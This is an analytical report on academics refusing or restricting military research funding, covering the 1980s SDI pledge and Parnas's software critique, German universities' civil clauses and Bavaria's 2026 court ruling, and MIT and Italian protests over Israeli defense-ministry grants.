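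Congress's restrictions on defense funding also affected the research that survived. The chief of naval research decided that the Navy's nuclear physicists should work toward controlling fusion on Earth instead of studying how stars produce energy. According to GAO, new Air Force rules required a written assessment of whether each project suited the Air Force better than another agency. Scientists who had once used Navy money to study whatever interested them now had to accept a stated naval purpose or find a civilian sponsor. Few could count on finding one, because Congress had restricted the Defense Department's money before providing a replacement.

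Some opponents of military research saw an advantage in these limits. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, argued that for a time military work had either left the universities or become more obviously connected with academic work, which made the moral and political issues easier to examine. For example, a student could judge a professor's grant more easily if its file named a weapon. But the controversy began to fade in the mid-1970s, so fewer people examined these issues.

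## The pledge to refuse missile-defense money in the 1980s

In 1985, thousands of academics opposed to military research signed individual pledges to refuse money from one program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Vietnam-era protesters had instead demanded rules for whole universities. SDI still had far more applicants than it could fund, but the pledge probably helped the program's critics in Congress.

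The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began with a March 1983 speech in which President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The program, nicknamed Star Wars, paid for research on detecting Soviet missiles and shooting them down, partly from space. In the fall of 1984 its managers opened an Office of Innovative Science and Technology, under James Ionson, to recruit universities and small businesses. According to *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of Science for the People's magazine, SDI money for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars. All of it came from budget category 6.3, advanced technology development, although SDI's spokesman described the academics' proposals as basic research.

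### The pledge and its signers

David Wright, a postdoc, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, led the campaign at Cornell, which began in May 1985. In mid-June they began circulating a petition among the faculty, Physics Today reported. They soon began working with John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, and the two groups sent a joint pledge to science and engineering departments around the country.

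*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints the full pledge, whose signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that no defense could reliably protect the American population from a Soviet attack, and that a weaker one would only speed up the arms race. They also feared for academic freedom, because SDI officials admitted that successful unclassified projects might become classified.

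Their most distinctive argument was that a researcher who took the money would lend SDI credibility even while opposing it, because the administration wanted prestigious universities in the program to help win over Congress. The usual reply that someone else will do the research is less effective here, because a less famous replacement would impress Congress less. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, said that no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" in every application. Cornell did require a kind of disclaimer, in which applicants had to tell SDI that the university didn't permit classified research and that sponsors couldn't use its name in publicity.

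By October 1985, 75% of Princeton's physics faculty and 60% of its mathematics faculty had signed the pledge, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. In May 1986 the organizers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed nationwide. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

A random survey is a better guide to what physicists thought than a petition, which counts only the people who agree with it. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* describes telephone interviews with 549 members of the American Physical Society, paid for by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI. The physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, but they favored basic laboratory research on it by 77% to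 21%. The pledge therefore went further than the typical physicist would have, since its signers refused money even for laboratory research.

### Computer scientists organize

In late 1985, Clark Thompson, an assistant professor at Berkeley, circulated a similar statement among his fellow computer scientists. Eight people signed the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, including the theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum. Much of its wording matches the Cornell and Illinois pledge, but it leaves out the passages on academic freedom and on lending a university's name to the program. The signers refused money only from the organization that ran SDI, so they could still accept it from DARPA or the Navy.

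A wider refusal would have cost computer scientists much of their funding. At a 1986 panel discussion, published as *Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics* (Browder, Chandra and colleagues, 1987), the mathematician Michael Shub said that the Defense Department's share of funding for computer science had grown from 30% in 1976 to 53% in 1985. Karp, who moderated, said that DARPA alone could "make or break a computer science department".

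Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) opposed military uses of computing more broadly. It grew out of a 1981 mailing list for employees of Xerox's Palo Alto research center who were worried about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how members debated whether to call military systems wrong or to argue only that they wouldn't work. In public they mostly made the technical argument, including against DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to develop AI for uses such as driverless vehicles and managing naval battles. Three of the group's leaders warned that AI systems might act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated. Robustness researchers now study the same problem, often with DARPA funding.

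Terry Winograd, a Stanford AI researcher who later became CPSR's president, wrote about military funding in 1984. Drawing partly on his account, Finn and DuPont explain that a job at Xerox was one known way to do computing research without pressure to apply to DARPA. CPSR members elsewhere had less protection, and some lost opportunities because the military funded so much of their field. A major computing conference also refused to give CPSR a booth.

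### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

David Parnas, the most prominent computer scientist to reject SDI, had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. He joined a ten-member SDI panel on the computing needed to manage a missile battle. Members earned $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. He resigned on June 28, 1985, and submitted eight short essays explaining why.

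Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a purely mechanical system, a small change in the input normally causes a small change in the output, so engineers can infer a lot from a few tests. In software, a tiny change can make the program follow a completely different path, and there are too many paths to test. If a program's behavior depends on 60 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would take more than 36,000 years to test them all.

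Most software becomes reliable enough anyway, because people use it, find the errors and fix them. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's programmers would have no such opportunity:

- They couldn't test the system under realistic conditions before a Soviet attack, and the attack would be over before they could correct a mistake.
- They would have to write software to tell warheads from decoys without knowing what either would look like.
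- The software would run on a network of computers, and nobody could predict which of them would survive the attack.

Parnas did not expect better methods to solve this. In 1985, researchers could prove only small programs correct, and the proofs he had seen were for programs well under 500 lines long. He trusted AI programs based on experts' rules of thumb even less than ordinary software, because their developers kept adding rules whenever a case went wrong. His best argument applies even with better tools, because a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong if nobody knows how the enemy will attack.

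John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a reply to Parnas and CPSR. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but verification doesn't solve the problem of the specification. A better reply is that Parnas was judging SDI by Reagan's goal, under which letting through even a few warheads would be a disaster. Software that sometimes failed might still protect missile silos, and more of the physicists in the random survey thought such a defense was likely to work than thought it was unlikely to. SDI officials complained that physicists wrongly assumed the aim was a perfect defense, but Reagan had given them good reason to assume this.

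Some of Parnas's colleagues privately agreed that the software was impossible but wanted SDI to continue because it might fund good research. In his last essay, he asked whether it was honest to accept money that the public was spending in the hope of a working shield. He also thought SDI was an inefficient way to fund research, because its officials were too committed to the program to judge the work. A researcher who takes money from any military program they expect to fail faces the same question about honesty.

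In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), Parnas said he would never work on nuclear weapons but might work on others, and he approved of weapons precise enough to spare civilians. He had expected to lose all his military contracts after speaking out and was surprised to keep them, but by then he no longer wanted new ones from the US military.

### Did the pledge work?

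Parnas wrote that if everyone who doubted the shield refused to take part, "there will be no program", but nothing like that happened. An SDI spokesman said the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. If all the proposals were good enough to fund, researchers would have had to withdraw more than 2,700 before any award went unfilled. Even Gronlund conceded that "lots of people" were still willing to do the work.

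Ionson, the program's chief scientist, said the pledge would have no impact "whatsoever" and that the vast majority of signers worked in irrelevant fields. But he had also said his orders were to recruit the country's "most brilliant minds". Science for the People reported that when many of them refused, he said two second-rate scientists were as good as a first-rate one. The pledge may therefore have lowered the quality of the research, though nobody seems to have measured this.

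The organizers said they wanted to persuade the public and Congress. They seem to have had little success with the public. In November 1985, 58% of Americans in a CBS and New York Times poll thought a Star Wars system could work, down only slightly from 62% in January. Gronlund later spoke to almost 300 peace activists at a conference in Texas and found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott.

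They probably did better in Congress, where they regularly briefed members. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, dismissed its opponents in the fall of 1985 as "only a few diehards". A year later he admitted the campaign for signatures was "having a lot of impact". Senator J. Bennett Johnston said scientists had torn "the veil of hype" from the program.

SDI also received far less money than the administration wanted. The original plan was for $26 billion over five years, or $5.2 billion a year. Finn and DuPont put the actual cost at $22 billion over eight years, an average of $2.75 billion a year. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the space-based defense was never built.

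It is hard to say how much of this was due to the pledge. Another 2,100 scientists at government and industrial laboratories signed a letter urging Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. In 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least ten more years of research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defense. The Cold War was also ending. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he couldn't separate the boycott's effect from that of all the other criticism, "but it all adds up".

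Finn and DuPont think CPSR had significant influence in this period. They think it stood out from other antiwar groups because its members questioned whether the computers would work, and that their willingness to risk jobs and contracts gave them credibility. The pledge probably helped in a similar way. Gronlund claimed only that the boycott and other bad publicity made it easier for critics in Congress to make their case, which is believable. The boycott didn't stop the government from spending $22 billion.

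### Persuasion and pressure

Jack Ruina shared the organizers' concern about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. He argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that academics are right to judge each other's research on its merits, but that they harm the university when they press colleagues over which causes are just. An untenured physicist in a department where three-quarters of the faculty had signed might reasonably have worried about the next promotion vote. The organizers probably added to the pressure by publicizing how many people had signed in each department.

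Still, academic freedom includes trying to persuade colleagues. Karp had encouraged others to join his refusal, but in 1986 he condemned using peer pressure "to tyrannize one's colleagues". Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge in MIT's physics department, later saw little point in continuing because she didn't want to harass people who had chosen not to sign.

Researchers who refused also came under pressure. The mathematician William Thurston, looking for money for computing at Princeton, kept hearing of military funds he could apply for. In *Military funding in mathematics* (1987), he wrote that more than one person had criticized him on ethical grounds for not taking them. The director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered an end to all collaboration with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism. Donald Hicks,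 who oversaw the Pentagon's research contracts, said that scientists were free to keep their mouths shut and he was free not to give them money. The Defense Department said he was speaking hypothetically.

Some faculty wanted a rule for the whole university. At Tufts, a large majority voted that SDI research should not take place on campus, but the administration wouldn't prohibit any kind of research.

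About 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on SDI and military funding, nearly twice as many as usually vote for its officers, according to Shulman in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. A 57% majority decided that the society would not support SDI and that its representatives would not seek SDI money. Members also agreed, by two to one, that military funding could "skew and ultimately injure" mathematics, and urged efforts to increase the share of money from other sources.

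These resolutions avoided most of what Ruina objected to, because individual mathematicians could still accept any award. They also addressed a warning from Morris Hirsch, a Berkeley mathematician on the 1986 panel, that people who simply turned down military money would never "be heard of again in this discussion". He wanted the professional societies to lobby Congress for civilian funding instead, so that fewer mathematicians would have to choose between military money and none.

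### What made mass refusal possible

Most signers gave up little by refusing. Ionson's office was less than a year old when the pledge began, so few academics depended on it, and signers could keep their grants from other agencies. In mathematics, the NSF still supplied 58% of federal support in 1985. Refusing was much harder for researchers whose work SDI already funded. SDI paid for about a quarter of the research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1985, according to Physics Today. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, said that for staff at government and industrial laboratories, pledging not to work on SDI would be the same as saying they wanted to quit. He and his colleagues therefore wrote to Congress instead.

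SDI was also unusually easy to oppose. It had a single name and its own budget, and people could reject Reagan's goal for it without objecting to weapons in general. In the random survey, more physicists approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, and 47% approved of Reagan's overall performance. Many of these physicists would not have signed a pledge against all military research. Opposing defense money for AI robustness is harder because the money comes from many programs and opponents often agree that the research could succeed.

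The pledge was also politically useful as a list of scientists who didn't support SDI, because Congress voted on the program's budget every year and the administration kept claiming that scientists supported it.

The organizers struggled to keep going once these conditions changed. Weissman said people burned out and were hard to replace, especially when the campaign seemed to have achieved its goal. One Cornell activist suggested a new pledge against military funding in general, but he could say only that "a surprising number" of people might sign. CPSR's membership fell from a peak of 3,100 in 1988–89 to 2,100 by 1991, as the Cold War was ending.

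## German universities that bar military research

About 60 German universities have a civil clause, a rule that commits research to civilian or peaceful purposes. A civil clause covers a whole university, including staff who disagree with it, whereas the American pledge against missile-defense money bound only those who signed it. Civil clauses are easier to adopt than to enforce, and they have lost support since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bavaria banned them in 2024. In March 2026, its constitutional court left the ban in place but struck down a duty to cooperate with the armed forces on request.

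### Where a clause can sit

The University of Bremen adopted its clause against military research in 1986. Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, describes it as the first such voluntary commitment by a German university and attributes it to the university's left-wing view of itself. In Berlin, the occupying powers had already barred military research in the 1950s. The city's Technical University recommitted to that ban in 1991, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats (CDU).

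A clause barring military research can be a resolution of a university's academic senate, part of the university's basic statute, or part of state law. A resolution is the weakest form because it relies mainly on staff choosing to comply. A statute has more force within the university, but the university can rewrite it. A state law applies to every public university in the state, and only the state parliament can change it.

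The table compares five versions of the clause. The text of the resolution comes from the left-wing newspaper junge Welt. Kassel's old rule comes from *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the website of the staff campaign Zivile Universität Kassel, and its new rule from Hog's *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (2026). Bremen's law comes from the Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Drittes Hochschulreformgesetz* (2015), the bill that enacted the state's clause, and Thuringia's from the Thüringer Landtag's *Umsetzung der Zivilklausel an den Hochschulen in Thüringen* (2025).

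| Clause | Form | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Hochschule Bremen, a university of applied sciences | Resolution | Members should turn down research topics and money with a military aim |
| University of Kassel, until November 2026 | University statute | Research and teaching must have only peaceful aims and should serve civil purposes |
| University of Kassel, since then | Preamble to the statute | Researchers should contribute to peaceful coexistence and be aware that civil and military uses are hard to separate |
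| Bremen, since 2015 | State law | Universities pursue "exclusively peaceful purposes" and should spend outside money only on projects that serve them |
| Thuringia | State law | Each university writes its own clause, guided by moral and ethical standards |

The choice between "peaceful" and "civil" matters because someone who believes that a strong army deters Russia could call a better air-defense system peaceful, but nobody could call it civil. Kassel's new wording keeps the idea of peace but drops the commitment to civil purposes.

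### How many clauses remain

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counts about 60 universities with clauses barring military research, or about 15% of Germany's roughly 400 universities and colleges. *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026) reports about 70 clauses, including those at research institutes. Both counts appear to predate Kassel's change.

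By the foundation's count, three states have a clause in their higher-education laws: Bremen, Thuringia and, since 2021, Saxony-Anhalt. Lower Saxony dropped its clause in 2002 and North Rhine-Westphalia in 2019. The campaign group Hochschulen für den Frieden (2018) also counted Hesse and Brandenburg, so the total probably depends on how explicit the wording must be to count.

A state law can lead many institutions to adopt clauses quickly. North Rhine-Westphalia passed its law in September 2014, and the campaign group lists at least 15 institutions there with clauses dated between June and November 2015, including RWTH Aachen, a large technical university. The state repealed its own clause in 2019, but that did not by itself repeal the institutions' clauses.

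### A robustness project under Bremen's law

A civil clause restricts research based on its purpose, not on whether it is secret, as American bans on classified research do. When Bremen's government proposed its law in 2015, Hochschule Bremen objected that any research result could have both peaceful and military uses. The government replied that the researchers' purpose is what counts, since misuse is always possible. The German professors' association warned that the clause would stop all research with any conceivable military use. The government agreed that such a rule would be unworkable and unconstitutional, but said it was not proposing one.

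Suppose a team in Bremen wants to make image classifiers resist adversarial patches. The project complies with the rule if a carmaker funds it so that its cars can read street signs, even if a weapons designer later uses the published method. But if a drone manufacturer funds the team to protect a targeting system, the project very probably breaks the rule.

Bremen's law is hard to apply to a grant from the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, for a general method that the team will publish in full. The law restricts which projects a university can spend outside money on, but not the source of the money, so the grant isn't automatically forbidden. The team can say its purpose is to understand neural networks, while the sponsor presumably wants weapons that are harder to fool. Students at Stanford found in 1969 that professors and military officials described the same projects very differently,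 and anyone applying Bremen's law would have to decide which description to believe.

The applicant is usually the first to decide whether a project complies with the clause. The state of Bremen left the procedure to the universities, and Hochschule Bremen's academic senate asked the university's leadership to make researchers check their projects against the clause when they apply for funding. A colleague who disagrees can point to an older provision of Bremen's law, quoted by FIfF (2012), a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace. Under that provision, university members who learn of research that could threaten peaceful coexistence should make it public and discuss it within the university.

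Some disputes may also go to an ethics committee for "security-relevant" research. Germany's science academy and its main research funder support these committees, and Brosius and colleagues regard civil clauses as an essential guide for them. But the committees do more than enforce the clauses. In the interview *Militärforschung* (2026), Britta Siegmund, co-chair of a national committee on such research, traces the public debate to two 2012 papers on gain-of-function mutations, which give an organism new abilities. The staff campaign at Kassel wanted a stronger committee, elected and able to make decisions that bind the university.

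Bremen's government rejected a trade union proposal that university heads report every year on whether their institution was complying with the clause. Its bill did provide for a database of externally funded research and for publishing contracts, subject to sponsors' legitimate interests. The University of Bremen's deans objected that the database would massively harm those sponsors. The database could still do more to enforce the clause than the clause's wording, because people can only object to projects they know about.

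Documented refusals are hard to find, and none seems to involve AI or robotics. Disputes are easier to find. In 2012 the Left Party's group in Bremen's parliament called for an end to the arms industry's activities at the state's universities (Die Linke in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft's *Aktivitäten der Rüstungsindustrie an Bremischen Hochschulen unterbinden* (2012)). Böhm writes that repeated arguments over work with arms companies led to the 2015 law, so the voluntary clause evidently hadn't settled the matter. A clause might also discourage researchers from applying for military money, which would leave no record.

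### Bavaria's ban

Bavaria's parliament took the opposite course in July 2024, with a law to support the Bundeswehr. For universities, the law made four changes:

- They should cooperate with the Bundeswehr.
- They must cooperate if the Bundeswehr asks and the state's science ministry finds this necessary for national security.
- Research results may also serve the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies.
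- Universities may not restrict research to civil uses.

A trade union and many other applicants challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court, under a procedure that lets anyone ask whether a state law violates the fundamental rights in the state constitution. Both sides appealed to academic freedom. The applicants argued that this freedom includes choosing research partners and setting ethical standards, so a university that excludes military work is exercising it. The state government called the law a "prohibition of a prohibition" that protected professors who wanted to do military research.

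The judges largely accepted the government's view of academic freedom. According to *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), banning civil clauses gives individual researchers more freedom because it removes a limit their university might have imposed. Nobody has to do military research.

A university also has its own academic freedom, which it can invoke against state interference. But the judges held that a civil clause doesn't protect independent research, because it rules some research out, and that a university can't invoke its freedom against its own researchers.

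The judges accepted that the ban limits self-government by taking away part of a university's power to write its own statutes, but they said that at most a university could bring that complaint. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), no university or faculty was among the applicants. The court therefore dismissed the challenge to the ban as inadmissible. The ban remains in force, but a Bavarian university could still try to challenge it.

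The court's reasoning is convincing for a professor who works alone and wants a Bundeswehr grant, but the court gave less attention to the effect on colleagues. A military contract can bring secrecy and limits on foreign staff into a shared laboratory, where they also apply to people who never chose the contract.

### Why the compulsory cooperation failed

The court declared the duty to cooperate on request void, mainly because Germany's constitution leaves defense legislation to the federal parliament. The duty depended on a request from the Bundeswehr and a test of national security, which showed that it was a defense measure even though it appeared in a higher-education law. The court left the general instruction to cooperate in place because it doesn't specify a defense purpose. Verfassungsblog's *Bayerns Weg zur Förderung der Bundeswehr* (2025), a legal critique published over a year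 before the ruling, raised doubts about whether Bavaria had the power to pass the law.

The judges also found that the duty violated academic freedom, but only because a state can't restrict a freedom through a law it has no power to make. They didn't decide whether the federal parliament could impose the same duty. For now, the Bundeswehr can't use Bavarian law to force a university to test its AI systems.

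The ban on civil clauses may have overridden at least one existing rule, because the 2018 campaign list includes a 2016 clause at Erlangen-Nuremberg, a Bavarian university. In its report on the ruling, junge Welt called the ban more serious than the part of the law that has schools work with Bundeswehr officers on political education. The judges stressed that individuals may refuse military work, so Bavarian researchers who object to it could still sign individual pledges, as American opponents of missile defense did.

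### Kassel and Bremen in 2026

The University of Kassel, in Hesse, changed its clause without pressure from a court. In July, ntv's *Uni Kassel ringt um Zivilklausel* (2026) reported that the academic senate had postponed the decision amid protests. Students then voted by 82% to keep the clause, and hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, signed a petition for it, according to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026). The campaign didn't give the turnout for the student vote. The senate approved the change on November 4, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). Early the next morning, police ended a brief occupation of a lecture hall (Universität Kassel's *Kurzzeitige Hörsaalbesetzung beendet* (2026)).

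Bremen's law may be next. On December 3, the CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they would sue to have the clause abolished. Böhm reports that Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed putting it into law and is now the state's science minister, also wants to drop it.

The Bavarian judges' view that a civil clause limits individual researchers would help the CDU and FDP, although the ruling doesn't bind a court in Bremen and the judges did not find civil clauses unconstitutional. In 2015 Bremen's government argued that its law didn't interfere with academic freedom, because it required only what the universities had already promised and left enforcement to them. That is a weak reply to a professor who never agreed to the promise. The universities opposed the law as an intrusion, and the state's justice minister noted that legal scholars disagreed about whether such clauses were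 constitutional.

Bremen's universities cited autonomy when they objected to the state imposing a clause, as did critics of Bavaria's ban on such clauses. Stephan Theobald, a member of Kassel's academic senate, also cited it when he explained the change there in Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*. Autonomy is a good reason to let each university decide whether to have a clause, but it isn't a reason for or against having one.

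### The case for and against

The argument for dropping the clauses is mainly about Russia. *Zeitenwende auch im Land Bremen wagen* (CDU-Fraktion Bremen, 2024), a motion by the party's members of the state parliament, argues that a ban on military research no longer suits a Germany that has to rebuild its defenses. Another of their motions (Bremische Bürgerschaft, 2025) adds that the clause limits work with companies and the outside funding it brings, and that Germany needs Bremen's maritime research. The state government replied that nobody could reliably measure the effect on company funding, so it saw no point in paying for a study (Rathaus Bremen, 2025). The clause may therefore reduce funding, but this is unproven.

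Brosius and colleagues, who want to keep the clauses, worry about researchers' dependence on sponsors. Outside funding at German universities has grown to about €11 billion, or 28% of their funding, and usually pays for temporary jobs. Researchers who need the next grant have a reason to produce what the sponsor wants, and military sponsors might also require secrecy and ban publication. They recommend doing most military research outside public universities. This would protect teaching and open research, but the military work would continue elsewhere, as it did after MIT and Stanford moved theirs.

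Supporters of Kassel's change also argued that civil and military research can no longer be separated. Stefan Stache, who represents a trade union list in the academic senate, answered that armies have always been able to use civilian goods and that people can still tell what a project is for. He is right about most projects, including one to fit a patch-resistant classifier to a Bundeswehr drone. A civil clause could keep a university team from doing that work, but the drone's manufacturer could still read the team's papers and do it.

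## Campus protests since 2024 against research paid for by defense ministries

Students who have campaigned at MIT since 2024 object to a research sponsor, Israel's Ministry of Defense, because of how the Israeli military has fought in Gaza, whereas German civil clauses restrict research because of its purpose. MIT refused to end the ministry's grants. One professor gave up his grant in 2025, and MIT closed access to the records that students had used to find the grant.

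### How much money was involved

The protesters took their figures from MIT's own records. GBH (2024), Boston's public broadcaster, reported their totals as over $11 million authorized since 2015 and nearly $4 million spent. The authorized total is far too high because the protesters counted a project's whole budget again in every year it appeared. One underwater-monitoring project had a budget of $300,000 but adds $1.5 million to the total. Counting each project once gives about $3.4 million through fiscal 2023.

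The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* (2025) gives the campaign's later figure of more than $3.7 million spent since 2015. This seems to be adjusted for inflation, since recorded spending through fiscal 2023 was about $3.2 million.

MIT said in May 2024 that only three contracts were still active, worth a total of $180,000. *Research for human rights abuses* (2024), a protester's column in the student newspaper The Tech, put the current budget at $1.6 million. That figure matches the total value of all projects in the fiscal 2023 records, including several that had already expired, so MIT's figure better reflects what was at stake. The column also estimated that the grants made up only about 1% of each laboratory's budget. MIT could easily have replaced the money, and it refused to end the contracts on principle.

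Several of the projects concerned AI or robotics:

- **Coreset compression** (a budget of $300,000) was about shrinking large data sets. If a robot's sensor records a million points, the algorithm might keep 1,000 and give each a weight, so that a calculation on the small set gives nearly the same answer.
- **Autonomous robotic swarms** ($120,000) was about how groups of robots perceive their surroundings and coordinate.
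- **Pursuit-evasion games** (about $360,000) was about planning a route when one party is chasing another.

Other grants paid for work on lasers, quantum computing and magnetic sensors.

### What the research was for

The coreset project became the center of the dispute because Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, led it with the University of Haifa. In November 2024 the MIT Coalition for Palestine, an alliance of student and faculty groups, accused her in The Tech of developing algorithms for military surveillance.

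The newspaper retracted the article a month later, citing hostility toward Rus as well as factual errors. Montemayor (2024), in *NOTICE*, listed corrections made with Rus's help. According to these, the work was basic mathematics funded by the US government and could not be deployed in drones, contrary to the article's claim. MIT's provost and chancellor, Barnhart and Nobles, also defended the project in *Letter regarding events at CSAIL*, calling it fundamental research that could improve robotics in many fields, with results open to investigators everywhere.

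The protesters replied that Rus's own papers mentioned defense and surveillance. In *Dorm Spam Response to Sally 07/09/25* (2025), an email to students, they wrote that one paper from her Israeli-funded work had a coauthor at Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and that her Haifa collaborator had presented the research there. These details come only from the campaign.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because fundamental research can still be useful to an army. A better way to compress sensor data, for example, could help a delivery robot or a military drone. But the protesters haven't traced any MIT result to a weapon used in Gaza. The Intercept reports that Israel has used drones there and that the swarm project studied related technology, which shows only a possible use.

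Both sides also had a point about the money. MIT's records for the coreset grant list the US Defense Department as the primary sponsor and Israel's ministry as the direct sponsor, so the money seems to have come from the US but reached MIT through the Israeli ministry.

### Academic freedom and MIT's precedents

Protesters set up an encampment at MIT on April 21, 2024. The draft agreement they offered the university, published by the MIT Coalition for Palestine (2024), would have ended the ministry's current grants and barred future ones. MIT would have paid the graduate workers and research staff who lost funding, and the protesters would have left by April 28. The draft included no demand that MIT stop working for the US military.

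MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, said she would not compromise the academic freedom of faculty "in any field of study". The chancellor's office added that there were compelling reasons not to cancel agreements that individual professors had made in compliance with law and policy. GBH (2024) reported that police cleared the camp on May 10 and arrested ten people, and that dozens of students received interim suspensions. One organizer, Sam Ihns, answered the academic-freedom argument by quoting Vietnam-era MIT protesters, who had put the principle that people should not kill each other above the freedom to do any research one likes.

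Two alumni made a more practical reply in The Tech's *A response to President Kornbluth's letter to the alumni community* (2024). They recalled that when MIT had to explain donations from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, its previous president said that professors are not "on their own" in deciding whose money to take.

MIT had also ended research funding for political reasons before. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it broke with Skoltech, an institute it had helped found in Russia. According to the protester's column, this ended 45 grants totaling $14 million and affected 26 research groups, which received transitional funding. MIT could say that Skoltech was a university-wide partnership, whereas the Israeli grants belonged to individual professors. The difference is real, but it would have meant little to the 26 groups, which lost their grants whether or not they agreed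 with the decision.

These precedents show that MIT doesn't treat a professor's choice of sponsor as absolute, but not that it should have made the same choice about Israel. Many people at MIT would have objected if it had. Hundreds of pro-Israel demonstrators had rallied against the encampment. MIT could have let the current contracts run out and accepted no new ones without breaking a promise to any professor, but it would still have had to tell faculty that one country's military was unacceptable as a sponsor.

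### What happened to the named researchers

The campaign's one confirmed success was a professor's own decision to give up a grant. In the summer of 2025, a student group publicized on Instagram that Markus Buehler, a professor of civil engineering, had a grant from the Israeli military. He withdrew from it shortly afterward, according to The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (2025). MIT didn't comment, so the explanation for his withdrawal comes mainly from the campaigners, though the timing supports it.

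"Wanted" posters of Rus and other faculty appeared around campus in late 2024. MIT referred students to its disciplinary committee over what it called intimidation of people in the laboratory. But in the protesters' account, republished by ScheerPost (2024), MIT ordered several of them not to contact Rus and disciplined one student merely for writing the title of their article on a public chalkboard.

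On July 6, 2025, vandals spray-painted "Death to the IOF", a hostile name for the Israeli military, on the building that houses her laboratory. The group that claimed responsibility also wrote that the resistance "knows exactly where you work" (Israel Hayom, 2025). MIT increased police patrols and later said in *Updates from campus* that police had identified a suspect with no connection to the university.

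By then the coreset grant had been over for eight months. Cristantiello (2025), in *MIT building defaced with anti-Israel graffiti*, quotes Kornbluth's statement that it had ended as planned in November 2024, "unrelated to any pressure". The protesters answered in their email that at least three other grants were still running, and told Rus to pledge never to work with the Israeli military again. Researchers therefore can't count on criticism stopping when an award expires.

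It would be unfair to blame the student coalition for what an outside group painted on a building. But campaigners who single out one professor over a university-wide policy can't control who else will target that person. Rus couldn't change MIT's policy, and students and junior staff in her laboratory had even less say in it.

### MIT closes its records

MIT restricted access to its internal grant software after the coalition's December 2024 report. Students found a way around the restrictions in July 2025 and identified more contracts, including Buehler's. MIT then tightened access again and warned that unauthorized users could face discipline. In August its police issued a criminal trespass order to a lecturer and former student, citing unauthorized access to data.

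MIT also stopped publishing its "Brown Book", a yearly list of research sponsors. A spokesperson said this brought its reports into line with federal requirements and typical practice. Mila Halgren, a postdoctoral researcher and campaigner, told The Intercept that people at MIT now had no way to see who funded its research.

MIT does not appear to have ended its research for the Israeli ministry since then. In July 2026 it expanded a separate program that brings researchers from Israel to campus (Dizikes 2026, *MIT-Kalaniyot program expands, with new cohort of scholars*).

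The campaigners have also looked beyond MIT. Halgren (2026), in *US Universities Have Conducted at Least 70 Military Research Projects for Israel*, counted projects at at least 30 universities. An investigation by Drop Site News, summarized in Arabic by the newspaper Al-Manar (2026), found that American universities had received about $15 million from Israel's defense ministry and arms companies. This included $668,456 for a University of Connecticut project to predict where short- and medium-range projectiles will land, which is much harder to describe as mathematics with many uses than coreset compression is.

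### Italian universities and a joint research call

In Italy, students put similar demands to academic senates, where representatives of professors, staff and students decide on research and teaching. In early 2024 they opposed a foreign ministry call for joint projects with Israeli researchers on soil, on water, and on precision optics and quantum technology. No defense ministry was funding the projects, but protesters argued that the optics research could have military uses.

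The University of Turin's senate voted in March 2024 not to take part, citing the war in Gaza. Its existing agreements with Israeli universities stayed in force. The senate of the Scuola Normale Superiore, a small elite university in Pisa, asked the ministry to reconsider the call. In April, Sapienza University in Rome rejected a boycott, and students clashed with police the same day.

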